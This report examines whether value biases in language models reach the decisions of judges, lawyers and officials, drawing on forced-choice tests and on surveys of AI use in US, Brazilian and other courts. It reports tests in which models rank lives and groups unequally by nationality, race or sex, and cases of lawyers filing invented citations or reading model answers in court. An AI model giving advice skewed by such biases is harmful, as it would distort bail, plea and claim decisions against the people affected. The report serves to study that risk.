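# Do the Value Biases of Language Models Reach the Decisions of Judges, Lawyers and Officials?

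## The claim and the four things that must be true for it to hold

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer systems that produce text in response to written requests. Judges, lawyers and government officials use them at work for tasks ranging from correcting grammar to drafting rulings. Tests have found that many models favour some groups of people, countries and political positions over others. Whether these biases change the final decisions of courts and governments is a separate question.

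Arctotherium (2025), a researcher who publishes under that name, stated the worry bluntly in an essay that the online publication Pirate Wires ran on 24 October 2025. The essay built on a forced-choice test from *Utility Engineering*, a paper by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in the United States. They showed models two states of the world at a time, made them answer only "A" or "B", and fitted a ranking to thousands of such answers. By this measure GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, treated one Nigerian life as worth roughly twenty American ones. Arctotherium repeated the test on the models of October 2025 with new categories (race, sex and immigration status) and found that most of them ranked white people and men below other groups.

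The essay showed a pattern in how models answer one kind of question. Arctotherium extended this to courts and armies in a single sentence, writing that millions of people use models to make decisions every day, "including politicians, lawyers, judges, and even generals". Arctotherium gave no figure, survey or case to support this, and followed it with a rhetorical question about military analysts who might consult GPT-4o on a plan without knowing its preferences. Arctotherium repeated the passage almost word for word in a November 2025 follow-up on political affiliation and a December 2025 piece on Israelis and Palestinians.

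An assertion without evidence may still be true, and judges certainly do use these systems. But several things have to happen after a judge consults a language model for its bias to change a judgment.

### How a model acquires a bias that nobody chose

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, describes how developers build a language model. They start with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which they usually set at random. In pretraining, they run the model on an enormous amount of internet text and adjust the weights until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. By then the model has learned much grammar and many facts but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People wrote these examples at first, but older models now generate a growing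 share. Developers often then adjust the model further to better fit human preferences.

A bias can enter at any of these stages. Much of the pretraining text comes from elite media, universities and Wikipedia, and it reflects the assumptions of its writers. The annotators who write example answers may come mostly from one country or one kind of city, and their guidelines reflect somebody's idea of a good reply. This can happen without any of these people deciding that one group's interests should count for more than another's. Mazeika and colleagues warn that, by default, models will continue to adopt whatever values training happens to give them. However, Rozado's experiments measured finished models, so they do not show which of these plausible routes produced any particular bias.

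Some leanings are closer to choices. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), writing in *Lawfare*, argue that private interests inherently shape language models, which makes the models poor arbiters of what legal words mean. An organisation that installs a model can also add its own instructions. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial courts, on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and gave it hidden instructions and a library of about 129,000 judgments and statutes. A bias measured in plain GPT-4o may be stronger, weaker or absent in such a system.

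Here, *value bias* means a model's systematic tendency to favour some people, outcomes or political positions over others where the facts given do not justify it. A lawyer can catch a factual error such as an invented precedent by looking the case up. JudgeGPT makes this easier with footnotes that open the passages behind an answer, and Mehmood and colleagues trained judges to check them. These checks can miss a value bias, because the cases may be real and the summary of the law correct even though the model has given one fact more weight than it would have given the same fact in somebody else's file. The bias shows only when a tester submits the same file under a different name and the advice changes. Rozado's experiments made this kind of comparison by giving each model every pair of documents twice, with the labels for sex or ethnicity swapped the second time.

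### Four links, and one bail decision

For a value bias to change a decision, four things must all be true:

1. The person consults the model on a question that matters to the result.
2. The model's advice on that question is biased.
3. The person follows the advice.
4. The result survives review by colleagues or a higher court.

The share of decisions that a bias changes can never exceed the share that passes the weakest of these links.

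Take an invented case. A judge in a crowded trial court must decide whether a man who faces a burglary charge waits for trial at home or in jail. The file shows a steady job, no convictions and one missed court date three years ago. The man's name marks him as a member of an ethnic minority. Left alone, the judge would release him and make him report to the police every week. Suppose that the model on the judge's screen leans against that minority. (Ethnicity makes a cleaner example than nationality. In many places a court may lawfully count ties abroad towards the risk that a defendant will flee, and a difference in advice between a citizen and a foreigner then need not be a bias.)

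The requests that matter here are those that involve *substantive delegation*, which means asking a model to assess a case or write the reasoning, as opposed to finding, summarising or polishing text. Mehmood and colleagues, who sorted Pakistani judges' requests to JudgeGPT, give the example "should bail be granted based on these facts". The judge in the man's case might instead ask what the law on bail is, or decide on release and have the model tidy the wording of the order, and neither request would put the man's file in front of the model. About a fifth of the requests to JudgeGPT were substantive delegation. Nearly 60 per cent asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts, and roughly another fifth told the model to write up or edit something the judge had already settled. The sorting followed written instructions and used only what the judges typed, so it shows what they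 asked for but not what they did with the replies.

The boundary is less strict than the categories suggest. If the judge asks only for a summary of the file, the model still determines whether the missed court date or the steady job comes first. The answer to a purely abstract question can also settle a case. Curl and colleagues describe a debate among judges over whether to consult models on the "ordinary meaning" of legal text. If bail depended on whether burglary is a "violent" offence, the model's answer could decide the matter even if the model was never given the man's name.

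Even if the judge pastes in the whole file and asks for a recommendation, the model's bias has no effect if the model would have given the same answer whatever name was in the file. The bias has to be strong enough to change the recommendation in this particular case, and it may not be if the file also shows a steady job and a clean record. A model that ranks groups unequally in a forced-choice test may still give even-handed advice. Rozado gave 20 models pairs of documents and asked them to make choices such as which suspect to arrest, which accomplice should get the harsher sentence and which immigrant to deport. Across the unfavourable outcomes, no model showed a statistically significant difference by ethnicity, and the models picked men 51.3 per cent of the time, a trivial excess. Those documents contained relevant facts, whereas a forced choice between two groups of strangers gives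 the model nothing else to go on.

Even Rozado's design may overstate the bias the judge would encounter, since a bail hearing concerns one person. Rozado describes an earlier hiring study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but treated men and women more equally when rating each résumé by itself. But a test that pools a dozen kinds of decision could also miss a bias specific to bail.

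Suppose, though, that the model does recommend jail, and would have recommended release for a man with a different name. The judge has read the same file and may disagree. *Adherence* is the share of cases in which a decision-maker adopts the model's recommendation, whatever their own view would have been. A judge who meant to release nine defendants out of ten, and whose model recommends release for the same nine, has perfect adherence although the model has changed nothing. High adherence is therefore weak evidence of influence, and the cases that matter most are those where the recommendation differs from what the judge would have decided alone.

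A judge might defer to a model because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny that the same advice from a person would get. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to prefer human judgment even when the machine is clearly more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how people handle mistaken algorithmic scores, reviews earlier research on both. That research found that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. Accountability should therefore help with judges, whose work is public and who in some places face election. Our invented judge faces pressures in both directions. The judges in the Pakistani trial decided an average of 115 cases a month, which leaves little time to question a model's output. The earlier research also concerned older kinds of decision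 aids. A model that writes fluent reasons may be more persuasive than a bare score, or may give a careful reader more to object to.

A third pattern is *selective adherence*, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. A judge who distrusts the minority in question will take "jail" as confirmation and dismiss "release". The direction of the model's bias matters more than its size for such a judge, because a bias in the group's favour will mostly not affect the decision, even if it is as strong as a bias against the group that would. This matters for Arctotherium's claim because the rankings in the essay often favour groups that human prejudice has tended to disfavour.

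Suppose the judge orders jail, the man's lawyer appeals, and a second judge reads the file afresh and releases him within the week. The bias has kept him in jail for a few days but has not decided the final outcome. Review is a safeguard, but it catches some errors more easily than others. An invented precedent is easy to expose on appeal, while an order that cites the right law but gives slightly too much weight to one missed court date looks like an ordinary use of discretion, which higher courts are usually reluctant to overturn. The second judge may also consult the same model, in which case the review repeats the bias.

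Evidence on this link is thin because reversals take time to observe. Mehmood and colleagues could count how often parties appealed rulings within Pakistan's district courts, where other judges hear the appeals, but they expect it to take several years before they can see how often higher courts reverse rulings. Decisions by the generals and politicians in Arctotherium's sentence may not be open to appeal. A superior officer, a cabinet colleague or a legislature can review them, but an order carried out within the hour may get no review.

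### The same judge without the model

Even if all four conditions hold, decisions made with the model should be compared with those the same person would make without it, because judges have biases of their own. If the model's bias replaces a worse one, decisions become fairer even though the model's bias reaches all of them.

In a hypothetical example, 100 minority defendants and 100 majority defendants have files that match in every relevant respect. Working alone, one judge jails 30 of the minority defendants and 20 of the majority defendants, a gap of ten. The model alone would jail 26 and 22, a gap of four, so the judge would cut the gap by more than half by always following its advice. A second judge, who jails 23 from each group when working alone, would create a gap of four by doing the same. An audit of the model alone would find a gap of four in both cases, so it could not show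 whether the model's advice had narrowed or widened the gap in a judge's decisions.

To claim that biased models are changing judgments is to claim that those judgments differ from what they would otherwise have been. Comparing the model with a perfectly impartial judge instead tests whether the model is fair, which is useful to know, especially for anyone choosing between two models.

A judge cannot decide the same case twice with a fresh mind, so researchers compare groups of judges. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups: most received JudgeGPT with training in its use, 180 received it with only a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without getting the tool. Because assignment was random, any later difference between the groups beyond ordinary random variation should come from the tool and its training, not from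 a greater liking for new software among the judges who had access.

Even this design does not quite provide a comparison group of judges who work without a language model. In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges who had no access to JudgeGPT described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The trial can therefore measure the effect of adding one customised assistant, but not the overall effect of language models. As general-purpose chatbots spread, judges who use none of them become harder to find. The baseline also varies from court to court. Without a model, one judge might rely on an experienced clerk's memo, while another, tired and with only four minutes, might copy from last week's order.

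## Establishing how many judges use language models, and for what

A language model's bias can reach a judgment only if the judge or their staff consult the model. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking judges, reading a tool's usage logs, or looking for machine-written text in published rulings, but each method can produce a badly wrong figure.

### What surveys, logs and text detectors count

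A survey can cover every tool and every task, including a chatbot on a judge's own phone, but its accuracy depends on who replies, what they remember and how frank they are. Judges who have asked a chatbot how to rule have an obvious reason not to admit it. Others may not realise that reading the machine-written answer at the top of a web search counts as using a language model.

Usage logs avoid these problems because they record what people typed, as the JudgeGPT logs in Pakistan did. But a log covers only one tool, so it can miss most users. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a 2024 report by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers Brazil's courts, surveyed judges about generative AI, meaning language models and similar systems. Of the 831 who had tried it, 635 mainly used free versions and 191 paid for their own. Only five mainly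 used a version supplied by their court, so logs from the courts' own systems would have missed nearly all of the 831.

Text detection needs no cooperation from judges. One approach compares how often words that models use unusually often appear in rulings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Another scores each ruling on how machine-like it looks. Small error rates matter a lot here, because most rulings are probably still written by humans. Suppose that 50 rulings in 1,000 contain machine-written passages, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 3 per cent of the others. It will flag 45 rulings correctly and about 29 wrongly, so the total will be about one and a half times the true number, and about two in five of the flagged rulings will contain no machine-written passages.

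Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not establish how many judges use language models, or for what. Judges often copy passages from lawyers' briefs, so the machine-written text in a ruling may come from a lawyer's chatbot. A ruling that a judge wrote and had a model correct for grammar may look the same as one whose reasons the model wrote. And if a judge asks a model which side should win, then writes the ruling unaided, the ruling will contain no machine-written text.

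### The random-sample survey of US federal judges

The best evidence for the United States is a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They compiled a list of 1,738 active federal judges and randomly selected 502, about 29 per cent each of the bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire on 2 December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3 per cent) had replied when it closed on 19 December.

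Of those 112, 69 (61.6 per cent) had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Another 19.6 per cent used one monthly and 19.6 per cent "rarely", while 38.4 per cent had never used any of them.

The judges preferred legal products, which typically combine a language model with a database of cases and statutes. The most widely used was the research tool in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4 per cent had used at least rarely. ChatGPT followed at 28.6 per cent and CoCounsel, another legal product, at about 21 per cent. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini each reached about 15 per cent, and one judge had used Claude. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, 5.4 per cent of the judges used a legal tool daily and 9.8 per cent weekly, compared with 0.9 and 9.8 per cent for general-purpose tools. Anyone testing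 the models these judges use for bias should therefore include the legal products, since more of the judges had used Westlaw's tool than ChatGPT.

The survey's estimate of how many judges use AI also depended on how the question was worded. When a later question asked judges what they used AI for, 51 per cent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", well above the 38.4 per cent who had said "never" for every tool. A survey with only the later question would have put users at just under half. Fifteen judges had named a tool they used and then said they didn't use AI, including three who had reported weekly use. Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight, or use so infrequent that the judges forgot it.

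Use also varied with the type of judge. Among district judges, who run most federal trials, 46.5 per cent had never used a tool and 13.9 per cent used one at least weekly. Among bankruptcy judges, the figures were 35.5 and 32.2 per cent. Among magistrate judges, who usually take the first decision on bail in federal criminal cases, 21.9 per cent used a tool at least weekly, including 12.5 per cent who used one daily. Each group had only 31 to 43 members, so a few different answers would change the order of the groups.

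Law clerks often write the first draft of an opinion. The survey asked judges how others in their chambers used AI. Of the judges, 39.8 per cent said that their staff used it for legal research, about ten points more than said they did so themselves, and 45 per cent said that their staff did not use AI. Some said they did not know. About a fifth formally prohibited AI in chambers, and one judge wrote that anybody caught using it would probably lose their job, which gives clerks a good reason not to disclose their use. Another judge used no AI tools but received research from a spouse who did.

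### How far the silent judges could move the figure

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled. It is valid only if the 390 sampled judges who did not reply resemble the 112 who did, and nobody knows whether they do.

If *r* is the share of the judges who did not reply that have used an AI tool, then the share of all 502 is (69 + 390*r*) / 502. This is 13.7 per cent if none of them has used one and 91.4 per cent if all of them have. Neither extreme is likely, but ordinary differences between the two groups also matter. If the judges who did not reply use these tools at half the rate of those who did, the figure is about 38 per cent. Most federal judges have used AI at work only if at least 47 per cent of those who did not reply have done so. For weekly or daily use, the range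 is 5 to 83 per cent.

The direction of the error is uncertain too. Judges who like AI may have been more interested in replying. But the questionnaire required an email address, so replies were not anonymous, though they were confidential, and judges embarrassed about using AI may have chosen not to reply. The uneven response across the four types of judge matters less. Bankruptcy judges replied at a rate of 33.7 per cent and appeals judges at 11.8 per cent, but weighting each group by its true size only moves the headline figure from 62 to about 63 per cent.

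At least 69 of the 502 sampled judges, or just under one in seven, had used a tool by December 2025, and probably a good many more had. "More than 60 per cent of federal judges" is a fair description of those who replied, but applying it to the whole federal bench requires an assumption that the survey could not test.

### Early adopters and state courts

The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that supports American courts, based its *Judicial use of generative AI* on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges from ten states, held in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI, but this doesn't show how common use is, because the organisers chose judges they had identified as early adopters.

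Interviews reveal tasks that a tick-box form would miss. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges interviewed found the greatest benefit in administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches, though some also had models summarise long filings or draft written work. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, which describes a webinar on the research, reports that some judges ask for a primer on an industry's jargon before an expert testifies, and that some load their court's rules into a tool and tell it to answer only from those. The webinar also covered the risk of "shadow use", in which judges who fear sanctions keep using models quietly. Where this is common, surveys will underestimate how many judges use them.

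Surveys of state courts, which hear most American cases, give very different figures depending on whether respondents are asked about their own use of AI or their court's. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17 per cent of 443 judges and court professionals said their court was using generative AI. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports that an "overwhelming majority" of 116 respondents used AI at work in some capacity, mostly through public tools such as ChatGPT, but just over 10 per cent said their court had built AI into its operations.

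Most of the contradiction between the two surveys comes from differences in their questions. One figure counts use by courts and the other counts use by individuals, so they cannot show growth from 17 per cent to a large majority. A court may have bought no language model even though half of its staff use a chatbot.

The 2026 survey found that about half of judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, a higher rate than federal judges reported for themselves. But it groups judges with clerks, and its 116 respondents also include administrators and technical staff, so the number of judges behind the figure must be small. The Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, ran the survey with the National Center for State Courts. The company therefore has an interest in high numbers, though that does not make them wrong. One respondent, a judge who had lost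 a clerk to budget cuts, described using a combination of AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law and statutes.

### Brazil and the international figures

Brazil's survey went to far more judges than any of the American surveys. Between 16 May and 15 June 2024, the CNJ sent a questionnaire to every active judge and court employee. Replies came from 1,681 of 18,464 judges (9.1 per cent) and 16,844 of 278,755 staff (6 per cent). About half of each group had used generative AI. That figure includes personal uses such as planning a holiday, though people sometimes quote it as if it described work in court. Only about a third of users, or a sixth of all respondents, had used generative AI professionally, and between 75 and 80 per cent of users used it rarely or occasionally.

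The survey's size does little to solve the problem of non-response. More than nine in ten judges did not respond, so the share of all Brazilian judges who had tried generative AI could in principle be anywhere between 4.5 and 95 per cent. The CNJ report concludes that the data have no selection bias because respondents matched the judiciary in age and gender, but groups that match in these ways can still differ greatly in their interest in technology. Among respondents, 63.5 per cent of the judges who also taught had used these tools, against 46.5 per cent of the rest. If judges who teach were more likely to respond, the survey's overall rate is too high, and a check on age and gender would not have detected this.

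The later Brazilian figures mostly count institutions. Cardoso (2026), in *O uso da inteligência artificial pelos tribunais e juízes brasileiros*, summarises a 2025 study by the council, in which 45.8 per cent of courts and judicial councils reported using generative AI, mainly to write, improve and summarise legal documents. Among the professionals who used it, 57.6 per cent did so through personal email accounts. Cardoso also notes that most users in the 2024 survey had not told colleagues or superiors. In December 2025, CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) listed 82 generative projects that produce texts, summaries or drafts. Courts are clearly providing more of these tools, but the list counts each project once, regardless of how many people use it.

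A 2023 survey by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had a much wider reach. Tse (2024), in *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments*, reproduces the agency's summary, which reports that 44 per cent of "judicial operators" used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their work and 9 per cent had received training or guidelines. The respondents included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges. ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* gives the number of replies as just over 500 from 96 countries, or about five per country. The UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, has since repeated the 44 per cent figure in the present tense. The figure cannot serve as a rate for judges in any country, and after three years of rapid change it is a poor guide to current use anywhere.

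For the United Kingdom, the Law Gazette reports on focus groups in which 12 judges, five of them from the Supreme Court, discussed what AI might do for the courts. The study offers evidence of attitudes but no usage rate, and it proposed a randomised trial to get better data. For India, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes official tools that assist judges and translate documents, and a July 2025 Kerala High Court policy that bars the use of generative tools for legal reasoning and decisions in the district courts. This information does not establish whether judges use the official tools or comply with the ban.

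### Which tasks leave room for a value bias

A judge who uses a model every day to fix commas is less exposed to its values than one who asks it once how to rule. Exposure depends mostly on whether the request includes facts about the parties, because a model cannot favour a group it has no sign of, and on how much weighing the judge leaves to the model. The table orders the tasks on that basis, from least room for bias to most. It also gives the share of judges who selected each task, among the 110 federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' question on tasks. Judges could select more than one.

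| Task | What a bias could change | Judges reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing, managing case files | Very little | 4.5% for the two together |
| Editing the judge's own text | Tone and emphasis | 2.7% for court documents, 4.5% for other text |
| Legal research | Which rules and arguments the judge sees first | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents, summarising, preparing timelines | Which facts about the parties the judge sees | 15.5%, 7.3% and 5.5% |
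| Preparing questions for a hearing | Which side faces the harder questions | At least 4.5% |
| Drafting orders and opinions | The reasons and the weight of each fact | 1.8% |
| Informing or making a decision | The outcome | 4.5% and 1.8% |

New York's state courts treat translation and transcription as less sensitive than drafting, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). A transcription tool can still harm a party if it makes more errors with some accents than others, but anyone can check the transcript against the recording.

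Legal research is harder to classify because some requests require much more judgment than others. Looking up the deadline for an appeal requires almost none, but setting out the law on a contested subject requires a lot, even when the request mentions no party. The webinar that Cyberjustice Laboratory describes included an example from employment discrimination, where a model's outline of the law may favour the defence because more defence-side commentary is available online. The mechanism is plausible, but the example was an illustration, with no count to support it. Sometimes the research question is also one the court has to decide. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an American appeal in which the majority and the dissent each relied on ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge.

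Summaries rank above research because the parties' facts are in the file. *Judging AI* (2025), by the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez, who also co-wrote the federal survey, describes experiments with the record of a Texas voting-rights trial, which had about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. An intern and an AI tool each summarised how voters cast a ballot from their car. The intern's summary ended with the fact that the process may take more than 45 minutes. The tool's summary left this out and included testimony that the method was as secure as voting indoors. Rodriguez had asked the intern to cover only one witness, while the tool drew on several, so the difference is not evidence of bias. But each summary is accurate to its sources, and a judge who read only the intern's would get a different sense of how heavy the burden on voters was than a judge who read only the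 tool's.

After publishing the court's own ruling, Rodriguez had the tool, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write findings and legal conclusions on one claim. Only two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant. The draft applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs wanted, as Rodriguez had, but Rodriguez suspected that it did so because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. Few readers would have noticed such an influence, since the standard was correct. That model is now several generations old. A judge who tried the same thing today would get a much more usable draft, and so have less reason to discard it.

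The riskiest uses in the table are drafting filed documents, which two judges ticked, informing decisions (five) and making decisions (two). Some judges may have ticked more than one of these, so the total is between five and nine judges, or 4.5 to 8.2 per cent of those who answered and 9 to 17 per cent of the 54 who named any use. Including the preparation of questions for hearings would add a few more. About a fifth of requests in the JudgeGPT logs were substantive delegation, but a share of requests can't be compared directly with a share of judges.

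The true share among federal judges could well be higher. Judges would be least willing to admit these uses on a form that asks for an email address, and clerks may be doing some of them without the judge's knowledge. The share could also be lower, because the form did not define "make decisions", and a judge who let a tool choose a hearing date could truthfully have ticked it.

The survey also did not ask how often judges used AI for each task, so its percentages do not show the share of rulings involved. If the nine judges had normal caseloads and used a model in this way in one case out of ten, it would have played a part in fewer than one in a hundred of the 110 judges' decisions.

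## Establishing how lawyers and government officials use them

Value biases in language models could affect decisions through lawyers or officials, even if judges never use the models themselves. Lawyers on both sides may use chatbots to draft the arguments a judge must choose between, and a lawyer may have brought the case only because a model rated it worth bringing. Officials decide benefit claims, permits and policies, most of which never come before a judge.

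### How many lawyers use models, and for which tasks

The most useful figures come from repeated surveys of lawyers. *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of Texas attorneys used AI in 2026, up from 30 per cent in 2024. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, covered by ABA Journal, 30 per cent of respondents used AI, including 46 per cent of those in firms of 100 or more lawyers and 18 per cent of those who practised alone.

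8am, a company that sells business software to law firms, asked legal professionals separately about general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and tools built for legal work. Nearly 70 per cent used general-purpose tools, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and 42 per cent used legal tools, up from 21 per cent, according to ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports the highest figure, 83 per cent, from a survey of more than 700 lawyers.

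As with the judges, lawyers who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, so any of these levels could be too high. The growth is more reliable, because a survey that attracts enthusiasts each time will overstate use in both years, and much of that error cancels out when the two years are compared. 8am sells a product that gives it a commercial interest in rapid adoption, but the Texas bar sells no such product and found a similar rise.

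Lawyers also seem to use models far more often than judges do. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of lawyers at law firms used AI at least once a week, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27 to 47 per cent in a year. Of the federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey, 22.4 per cent used an AI tool weekly or daily. The two surveys differ in method, and the judges answered some months earlier, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a lawyer is more likely than the judge to use a model on a case.

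Legal research is the most common task in most of these surveys. In Texas, 53 per cent of the attorneys who used AI used it for research, about a third of all respondents. Among users of general-purpose tools in 8am's survey, 58 per cent used them to draft correspondence, the same share for general research, and 54 per cent to brainstorm, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). For the United Kingdom, Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026) gives 69 per cent for research, 62 per cent for summarising documents, and 53 per cent each for drafting and document review. One in ten respondents said they now depended on AI to do their job.

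"Brainstorming" deserves more attention than it gets because the label doesn't show how often it involves substantive delegation. A lawyer who brainstorms with a model may ask for a list of deposition topics, or may delegate a substantive question, such as whether the client has a case.

Lawyers also use different tools from judges. Among Texas attorneys who used AI, ChatGPT was the most widely used tool, at 63 per cent, with Westlaw and CoCounsel at 30 per cent. More federal judges used Westlaw's tool than ChatGPT. Bias tests on general-purpose models therefore reflect the tools lawyers use better than those federal judges use.

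Immigration lawyers deserve particular attention because Mazeika and colleagues found that models value lives unequally by nationality, among other attributes. In 8am's survey, 40 per cent of immigration lawyers used generative AI every day, compared with 28 per cent of all respondents. 8am attributes this to repetitive paperwork, form-filling and work in several languages, most of which leaves little room for bias. Their firms may know little about this use. In a survey covered by The Akron Legal News, only 17 per cent of immigration firms had adopted generative AI, the lowest rate of any practice area, despite heavy use by individual immigration lawyers. Across all practice areas, 43 per cent of 8am's respondents said their firm had no formal AI policy, and 54 per cent said it offered no training.

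### Decisions that come before the judge

Lawyers affect results through choices that courts don't record, such as which cases to take. Many personal injury lawyers pay the costs of a case and take a share of whatever the client wins. Suppose a lawyer takes a third and a typical case costs $20,000 to run. A claim is then worth taking only if it should bring in more than $60,000. If a language model's estimate is $65,000 for one client and $55,000 for another with the same injury, the lawyer would turn down the second client, who might then never sue.

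Suppose the prosecutor offers the man charged with burglary two years in prison for a guilty plea, while a conviction at trial would bring five. If only the length of the sentence matters, he should plead guilty when the chance of conviction is above 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. His lawyer pastes the file into a model and asks for that chance. The model's estimate is 45 per cent, which makes the expected sentence at trial 2.25 years, so the lawyer recommends the plea. If the client had a different name, the estimate would have been 35 per cent and the expected sentence 1.75 years, so the lawyer would have recommended a trial.

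The same ten-point lean would not have changed the advice if the evidence had put the chance of conviction near 90 per cent. Such a bias is hard to notice because it changes lawyers' advice only in close cases, where either recommendation looks reasonable.

A model's biases can also reach judges through the arguments that lawyers make or leave out. Courts mostly rule on the points that the parties raise. If a model's outline of the law omits a good defence and the lawyer doesn't think of it, the other side has no reason to raise it, and the judge may never consider it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists "arguments that quietly hurt the client" among the mistakes that AI makes in legal work.

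Having a lawyer on each side does not correct for a value bias that both lawyers' models share. If both models undervalue injuries to the claimant's group, the claimant's lawyer asks for less, the defendant's lawyer offers less, and the settlement falls further than it would if only one lawyer used a biased model. The adversarial system would correct for a model that flattered whoever was asking, because the claimant's lawyer would get too high a value, the defendant's lawyer would get too low a one, and the two errors would offset each other in negotiation.

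Review is also weaker here than in court. A guilty plea usually needs a judge's approval, but the judge checks that the defendant understands the plea and that it has some basis in fact, not whether another lawyer would have rated the odds differently. A client turned away by one lawyer cannot appeal that decision but can try another lawyer, who may use the same model.

It is much less clear how often lawyers delegate these judgments than how often they use the tools. In a 2025 survey, 72 per cent of respondents told Law360 they did not intend to use generative AI for client intake, the stage at which a firm decides whom to represent. Their intentions may have changed since, given how quickly other uses have grown. To settle the matter, a survey would have to ask lawyers whether they had asked a model to estimate the value of a claim or the odds of conviction, and whether the answer had changed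 their advice.

### Invented citations and the Illinois hearing

The best-known public count of lawyers' AI use is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI, most often a nonexistent case, so it does not measure value biases. Zeta's *Courts cracking down on error strewn AI assisted legal briefs*, an AFP news story, put the total at 1,600 in mid-2026. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

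The number of new cases appears to be falling. The database had 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, or about 200 for the full quarter at that pace. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But some of it may disappear as older cases are added. The total grew by about 730 between the middle of the year and late November, while the third and fourth quarters account for only 493 cases. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin added roughly 240 older cases in those months, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

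Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy from April 2026, 35 involved people representing themselves and 15 involved lawyers. Two of those 15 lawyers had used CoCounsel, which is built for legal work but did not prevent the errors. Other counts are smaller because they each cover one country. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October.

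Prosecutors have made the mistake as well, although Stanford CIS (2025), the university's Center for Internet and Society, found none in the 114 American cases involving lawyers that it filtered from the database. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post about the report, quotes the newspaper as understanding that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. This prosecutor might well have answered no to a survey question about "using AI at work".

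An invented citation is strong evidence that somebody filed a model's output without opening the case it cited. Such citations therefore bear on the third link, whether people follow what a model gives them. They show that some lawyers do, even when checking would take a minute and not checking can lead to a fine. They cannot measure how often lawyers use output unchecked, because the database omits lawyers who check their citations and those whose unchecked citations happen to be real.

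Charlotin's count also doesn't measure value bias. A model that invents a precedent will usually invent one for whichever side is asking. Charlotin records the court, the party, the tool where known, the kind of error and the penalty, but detecting a value bias would require comparing responses to the same request made for different clients. If developers eliminate invented cases, the count will fall to zero while any bias in the models' advice stays the same. That bias could even affect more legal work, because lawyers may check less once the obvious mistakes are gone. Invented cases also don't always affect the result. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file them still win because they were right on the merits.

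A hearing in Illinois in November 2026 gave a rare view of a lawyer relying on a model in real time. The case, *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, was a workplace disability claim before the federal judge Nancy Rosenstengel, and *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts her order. At the first question, the claimant's lawyer asked for a moment, explaining that he was writing notes into a "system" that would pull up the record. He then read his answer largely from his device, and he did the same for each later question. When the judge asked whether he was using AI, he readily said yes, and he kept using it after she told him to argue the case himself. She saw "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the answers were accurate or the arguments served his client.

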